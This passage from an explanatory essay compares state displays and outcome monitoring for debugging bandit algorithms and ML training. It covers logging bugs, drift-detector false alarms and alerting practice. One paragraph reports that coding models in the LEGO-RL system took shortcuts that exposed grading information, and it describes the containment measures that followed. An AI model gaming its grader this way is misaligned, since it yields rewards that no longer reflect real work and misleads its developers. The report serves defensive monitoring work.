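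Expertise also helps, but only if it covers what the display shows. The theoretical experts in the control-room experiments understood the physical relations on their screens. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied knew machine learning, but many of them didn't understand the plots. Vares's intended users have written or tuned a Thompson sampling program, so most of them should be able to read alpha and beta. But if they have the wrong discounting rule in mind, a plot that matches it will look fine to them.

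The number of variables has a less obvious effect. Nussbaumer and colleagues point out that a model with ten unknown quantities and four parallel runs already produces 40 plots for each type of diagnostic. TS-Insight would show up to 27 plots for AutoDiscover's nine strategies. Nobody can watch that many closely, so overload is a reasonable concern. But the control-room operators did better with displays that contained more information, and InferLog Holmes seemed to help most on the programs with more variables. (Task A was easy enough that there was little room for improvement, so this second pattern is weak.)

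In both cases the extra information helped people see where to look. The functional displays related the readings to one another, and InferLog Holmes ranked some variables as suspicious. The Whyline did this most thoroughly, by starting from the symptom and leaving out most of the program. Similarly, a dashboard for bandits could check every update in the log and open the plots for the first one that breaks the rule. On the present evidence, I expect this would help developers more than any change to the plots, though nobody has tested that either.

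### AI agents as readers

Much of this changes if an AI agent does the debugging. An agent can write a short program that applies the update rule to all 500 steps of a log, so it hardly matters whether alpha and beta come as a plot or as numbers. But the log needs to include them, because with only the choices and rewards, the agent could calculate what alpha and beta should have been but would have no recorded values to compare them with.

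Agents can still misread evidence, as the AI investigator in AuditBench sometimes did, though it was looking for hidden behaviours in finished models. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI agents debugging training runs with and without internal measurements.

Such a comparison would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could start with the 20 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced to test TrainCheck. They would give an agent the code and the loss curve in one condition, and add gradients, weight changes and comparisons between copies in the other. They would also test the agent on corrected versions of the programs to check for false alarms. An agent with no memory of earlier attempts could face the same bug in both conditions, which would avoid the practice effect that complicates the InferLog Holmes results.

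Repeating the experiment thousands of times would give a precise success rate for those 20 bugs, but the sample would still contain only 20 bugs. Some of the bugs and their fixes are also public, so an agent might reproduce the answer from its training data. The researchers could reduce this risk by planting new bugs of the same kinds.

They would also have to decide how much internal data to provide. A full record of Llama-3-8B's activations for even one short sentence would contain more than a million numbers. An agent could search such a record with code but would need some idea of what to search for.

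## What do outcomes reveal that state does not, and how can a monitor use both?

A person or an AI agent can check every update in a bandit's log and still miss a serious fault, because this check doesn't test whether the recorded rewards are correct. If the rewards are wrong, the program can follow its update rule perfectly and still produce a wrong estimate.

### Correct updates, wrong rewards

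Suppose 30% of the papers a strategy picks are relevant, but a bug in the logging code records half the successes as failures. After 200 papers, the expert has found 60 relevant ones, but the bandit has received only 30 rewards. Without discounting, the posterior is Beta(31,171), with a mean of 0.153 and a standard deviation of 0.025.

The update logic passes every check and the plots look healthy, but the belief band is narrowing around the wrong value, 0.15. The true rate is already almost six standard deviations above the mean, and more papers will only narrow the band further.

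An outcome view built from the same log has the same problem, because its success rate is 30/200 = 0.15. To find the fault, someone has to compare the log with labels that didn't pass through the faulty code. Of all the papers, 15% are relevant ones recorded as failures, and 85% are recorded as failures in total. So about 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 18% of the recorded failures are really successes. If the expert rereads 20 of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

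1 − 0.82²⁰ ≈ 98%.

One error could be a slip by the expert, but the expected number is between three and four, which would be hard to dismiss.

The damage depends on which strategies the bug affects. If it halves the rewards of all of them, true rates of 0.30 and 0.20 look like 0.15 and 0.10. The better strategy still looks better, but by the earlier formula for comparing two rates, the program needs about 680 pulls of each strategy instead of 290 to tell them apart. If the bug affects only the better strategy, its apparent rate of 0.15 is below the other's 0.20, and the program comes to prefer the worse one. If the reviewers also take their final list of papers from the same log, they lose half the relevant papers that an affected strategy found.

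Wrong rewards also occur in practice. Du and colleagues, who built the LEGO-RL system for training coding models, found that about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected had faulty test logic, which misapplied the known correct fix. The training program would use a reward from such a task like any other. The team also saw models take shortcuts that exposed grading information, so a high reward no longer meant good work. They now hide each project's version history while the model works and control the model's network access through a separate process that it can't modify.

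Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a similar problem in 1979. A relief valve opened to lower the reactor's pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. The indicator light worked as designed, just as alpha and beta do in the example, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close the valve. The commission's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* describes the remedy of showing these valves' actual position in the control room.

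### What outcome views do well

Outcomes are useful mainly because they depend on the whole system. A check of the update rule can find only violations of that rule, so it passes even if the developer chose the wrong rule. An independent measure of results also covers the labels, the predictive model, the code inside each strategy and faults that nobody has thought of. Google gives the example of a web server that reports success but delivers the wrong page. A test that requests a page and checks its content will catch this fault, which counting error codes would miss.

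Outcomes also measure what the system is for. Nobody starts a literature review to get correct posteriors, and a perfectly implemented algorithm can still be a poor choice for the job. Vares judges AutoDiscover by its results, mainly by a measure called Discovery Rate Efficiency:

(share of relevant papers found) / (share of all papers read).

If a collection has 2,000 papers, 40 of them relevant, and the expert finds 30 of those after reading 500 papers, the efficiency is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Reading in random order would score 1 on average. Vares tried 80 combinations of settings on each dataset and kept the one with the highest efficiency. Alpha and beta couldn't have been used to make that choice, because they don't show whether the expert would have found more papers with a different discount factor.

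This measure requires the total number of relevant papers, which nobody knows until the review is over. Many other systems have similar gaps. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 15 of which reported missing or late labels as a problem. Sometimes acting on a prediction prevents anyone from learning the true outcome. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it.

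### Alert on symptoms, debug with causes

Google's engineers distinguish "black-box" monitoring, which tests the behaviour that users can see, from "white-box" monitoring, which uses measurements from inside the system. They recommend paging someone (sending an alert that may interrupt their work or sleep) mainly for symptoms, such as slow responses, and keeping most information about causes, such as an overloaded processor or a damaged network cable, for debugging. A cause justifies a page only if it is very definite and will very soon do harm.

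Google's engineers say that they can react with urgency to a page only a few times a day before they tire. If pages come too often, people start to skim or ignore them, including the ones that matter. In a conference talk that drew on Google's handbook, Rabenstein (2016) added that causes and symptoms are only loosely connected in large systems. A failed machine or a fully used processor may be harmless, so an engineer learns very little from an alert about it.

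Internal measurements are still useful. Google relies heavily on white-box monitoring and uses black-box tests only modestly, though it considers them critical. Internal measurements can reveal that a disk will fill up in four hours, before any user notices, or expose failures that the system hides by retrying automatically. Similarly, discounting faults in idle arms don't affect the success rate until much later.

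Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause also depends on the person. Slow reads are a symptom for the engineer who runs a database, but a cause for the engineer whose website depends on it. Likewise, a wrong alpha is a symptom for the developer of a bandit program, but for the expert screening papers it is at most one possible cause of disappointing results that day.

Outcome alerts can be just as noisy as state alerts if they use a poor statistic. Google once set a target for the mean performance of a simulated customer of Bigtable, its internal database service. The slowest 5% of requests were often much slower than the rest, which pulled the mean past the target and set off large numbers of alerts. The team spent so much time sorting through them that it often missed the problems that affected real users. It turned off the email alerts and temporarily switched to an easier target, based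 on the response time that 75% of requests stay below. That gave the engineers time to fix the underlying causes.

### False alarms from internal and data signals

Many monitoring tools watch for "drift", a change in the data that a model receives. Naveed and colleagues point out that detectable drift doesn't necessarily mean a loss of performance. Unusual values in the state can likewise appear without harming the results.

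Some alarms go off even when there is no drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset about adults' incomes. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. One of the five detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts the values of a feature, such as age, into bins and computes

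PSI = Σ (p − q) × log(p / q),

where p is a bin's share of the new batch and q is its share of the reference data. Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

| Batch size | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average days with a false alarm, out of 30 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Sampling noise explains much of this. With ten bins and a batch of n records, chance alone gives a PSI of roughly 9/n. For a batch of 50, that is 0.18, just under the threshold, and any of the dataset's 14 features could exceed it. For a batch of 200, it is only about 0.045.

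The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions without using bins, did much better. It gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 on average at every batch size, and it detected up to 90% of the days with deliberately added drift. Another detector also had few false alarms, but it missed nearly all the drift. A low false alarm rate is therefore little evidence that a detector works unless someone has also tested it on real changes.

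Testing many features at once multiplies the false alarms. With 14 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

The Bonferroni correction reduces the chance of a false alarm by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which also makes real drift harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also raised false alarms far less than 51% of the time, so the software may have applied a correction in both cases. Singh's experiment is therefore better evidence about PSI and batch size than about the correction.

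Exact checks of a bandit's state don't have this problem. If the update rule gives an alpha of 30.45 and the log has 32, either the program or the check has a bug, because chance can't produce that mismatch. The risk comes from alerts on internal values that merely look unusual, such as a draw outside a belief band or a sudden drop in alpha.

Frequent false alarms can make people dismiss a true one. At Three Mile Island, the temperature of the pipe below the stuck valve rose well above the level that indicated an open valve. But the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, so the operators disregarded the reading.

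A system can limit false alarms by acting only when an outcome confirms the internal signal. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes retraining a model only if a detector flags drift, there are enough new labels to retrain safely, and performance has fallen past a threshold. If the detector flags drift but labels are scarce or performance has not fallen that far, the system sends an alert and monitors the model more closely. Google's engineers would probably put that alert on a dashboard instead of paging someone.

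### Choosing quantities for other users

Maher and colleagues had good reasons to show mostly outcomes in their interface for contextual bandits. They assumed only that users could read a dashboard with numbers on it. Given the raw weights of a regression or a neural network, these users would have had to do almost all the work of answering their questions themselves.

The headline percentage, which shows the uplift over the original offer, worked well for the simplest decision, whether to keep the bandit running. All three marketing professionals in the study said yes, relying only on that percentage. They also agreed on the two best offers after combining several parts of the display. The interface works with any bandit algorithm if the number of options is fairly small.

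Maher and colleagues conclude that designers can use technically complicated measures if they describe them in plain language. They blame the column title "expected benefit" for some of the confusion over value gain, because it made sense to statisticians but not to the interviewees. They are also encouraged that nobody objected to the statistics behind the interface. But the lack of objections could equally be a warning, since the interviewees accepted a number that none of them could define.

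The logging bug described above would not change the headline percentage either. Suppose the bandit's true success rate is 0.30 and the original offer's is 0.20. The uplift is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 50%. If the log loses half of all successes, the uplift is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10, which is still 50%. A game company could catch the error by comparing the logged revenue with its payment records, which come from a separate system.

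### What exposing state costs

Plots of state have to change when the algorithm does. TS-Insight suits only Thompson sampling and close variants, so a team that switches to another algorithm, such as UCB, has to build new plots just when it most needs to check its code. A plot of how many relevant papers the expert has found would still work.

Small changes can be more dangerous because the old display may seem to keep working. Suppose a developer adopts the rule that keeps the prior, and the program now stores the successes and failures without the starting counts of 1. If the column names in the log stay the same, the dashboard still draws plausible lines, but every count it reads is 1 too low. An arm with three successes and seven failures gets a displayed mean of 3/10 instead of 4/12, and an untried arm gets 0/0. This silent fault is in the monitor, but a developer could spend hours looking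 for it in the bandit.

Keeping the displays up to date takes engineers' time. In a Google team of 10 to 12 engineers responsible for a service's reliability, one or two typically work mainly on monitoring. Few of Google's teams maintain complicated alert rules about which component depends on which, because other engineers are always restructuring the system. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, seven sources reported that monitoring tools become hard to maintain and extend as the systems around them evolve. The displays also take extra computing time, which matters for neural networks but is negligible for bandits.

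State is also a poor basis for comparing algorithms. Vares compared AutoDiscover with two simpler systems that ranked papers using naive Bayes and logistic regression. Neither system has an alpha or a beta, so the comparison had to use results.

Even two versions of Thompson sampling can be hard to compare by their state. Discounted evidence can reach at most 20 pulls' worth if gamma is 0.95, but 100 if it is 0.99. If both versions always choose a strategy that succeeds 30% of the time, the first levels off at about 6 discounted successes and the second at about 30. The second version's alpha is therefore several times higher, although its strategy is no better.

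Google's engineers recommend simple, loose connections between systems, such as an interface that supplies summary data in a format that stays the same for a long time. A bandit program could do this by logging its predicted chance of success before each reward. Thompson sampling can use the posterior mean as its prediction and UCB can use the average reward, so the same dashboard could check both. The raw state would go in a separate part of the log, for tools that can read it.

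### One trace for both views

A monitor can use both views if each entry in the trace contains:

- the label the expert gave and, separately, the reward the bandit received;
- the chosen strategy, the paper it picked and the predicted chance of success;
- the algorithm's own state before the update, such as alpha, beta and the draws.

Recording the label and the reward separately allows an exact check for the logging bug, because the two should always match. The check can't detect a wrong label saved by the screening page, because both fields then contain the same error. The expert still has to reread some papers to catch those errors.

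The next step is to compare predictions with results. Over any series of papers, the expected number of successes is the sum of the predicted chances, p. The z-score measures how far the observed number is from it, in standard deviations:

z = (observed successes − Σp) / √(Σ p(1 − p)).

Comparing rewards with the program's own predictions is useful in a live review, where nobody knows what the success rate should be. The program makes each prediction before it sees the reward, so the selection effects that bias an arm's average success rate don't bias this comparison.

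Suppose a strategy has a posterior of Beta(31,71) and the program doesn't discount old evidence. The strategy's true success rate then drops to 0.10, and 5 of its next 50 papers are relevant. The program lowers its prediction after each failure, from 0.30 to about 0.24 by the end, so the predictions add up to about 13.3. The standard deviation is about 3.1, which gives

z = (5 − 13.3) / 3.1 ≈ −2.7.

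That is a good reason to open the alpha/beta plot, where the developer would see a lot of old evidence that never decays. A lower discount factor might help.

In the example with wrong rewards, the comparison depends heavily on which results are used. Suppose the program predicts a success rate of 0.15 for the next 100 papers the strategy picks. The standard deviation of the number of successes is √(100 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 3.6. The table shows typical results.

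| Source of the results | Expected successes | Observed successes | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the log | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Independent labels for the same papers | 15 | 30 | 4.2 |

The log matches the prediction because both contain the same error, but the independent labels differ strongly from the prediction. If a single posterior supplies all 100 predictions, the developer should also account for that posterior's uncertainty. With Beta(31,171), this lowers z to about 3.3, and a difference that large is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

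The alert threshold has to allow for repeated tests, as with drift. If the program is working correctly and the developer tests all nine of AutoDiscover's strategies, the chance that at least one z-score is above 2 or below -2 is about 34%. With a threshold of 3, the chance is about 2%. These figures assume enough papers for the normal approximation to hold, so a strategy with very few expected successes needs an exact calculation.

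A z-score near zero shows only that the predictions were accurate. A program could accurately predict that all its strategies will do badly, so the team still needs to measure how many relevant papers the expert is finding. The success rate should fall once the expert has found most of the relevant papers, so an alert after, for example, 50 papers in a row without a relevant one would eventually go off even in a healthy review. The alert would still be worth sending, because someone then has to decide whether to stop the review or look for a fault.

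When an alert goes off, the developer can work backwards through the trace, checking first whether the rewards match the labels, then whether each update follows the rule, and then whether old evidence is keeping the estimate out of date. If all of these look fine, the problem may be in the strategy's code, the predictive model or the collection of papers, and the developer can read the papers that the strategy picked. A program can run the first two checks after every step, so nobody has to watch 18 lines on a screen.

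LEGO-RL already works in a similar way, and its links between rewards and attempts also help the developers correct the outcomes. In one experiment, the system scored test tasks as zero when it had failed to run them properly, and four evaluations of the same model differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. After Du and colleagues excluded those tasks, the four scores agreed to within 0.8 points.

There is little direct evidence on how well such combined monitors work. Naveed and colleagues found no source that monitored all five layers of a system, from data preparation to the effect on the business. Most of the tools detect problems and send alerts automatically but leave people to find the causes. Finding the cause was the most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 sources. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use.

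The table suggests where each kind of user might start and what to check next.

| User | Task | Start with | Then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit developer | Find a bug in the update rule | Alpha and beta, with an automatic check of each update | Rewards against the expert's labels |
| Bandit developer | Choose a discount factor | Relevant papers found in simulated reviews | Decay of alpha and beta after a change in success rates |
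| Engineer on call | Decide whether something needs fixing now | Alerts on results | The trace around the time of the alert |
| Researcher | Compare different algorithms | Discovery Rate Efficiency or regret | Each algorithm's state, to explain the difference |
| Expert who screens papers | Decide whether to continue | Relevant papers found recently | A random sample of the unread papers |
| Review manager | Check that the records are right | Independent labels for a random sample | Predicted against observed successes |
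| Marketing manager | Keep or remove an offer | Estimated gain, with its uncertainty | Revenue in the payment records |
| Neural network developer | Find a silent training fault | Exact rules, such as matching copies of weights | Loss and scores on test tasks |
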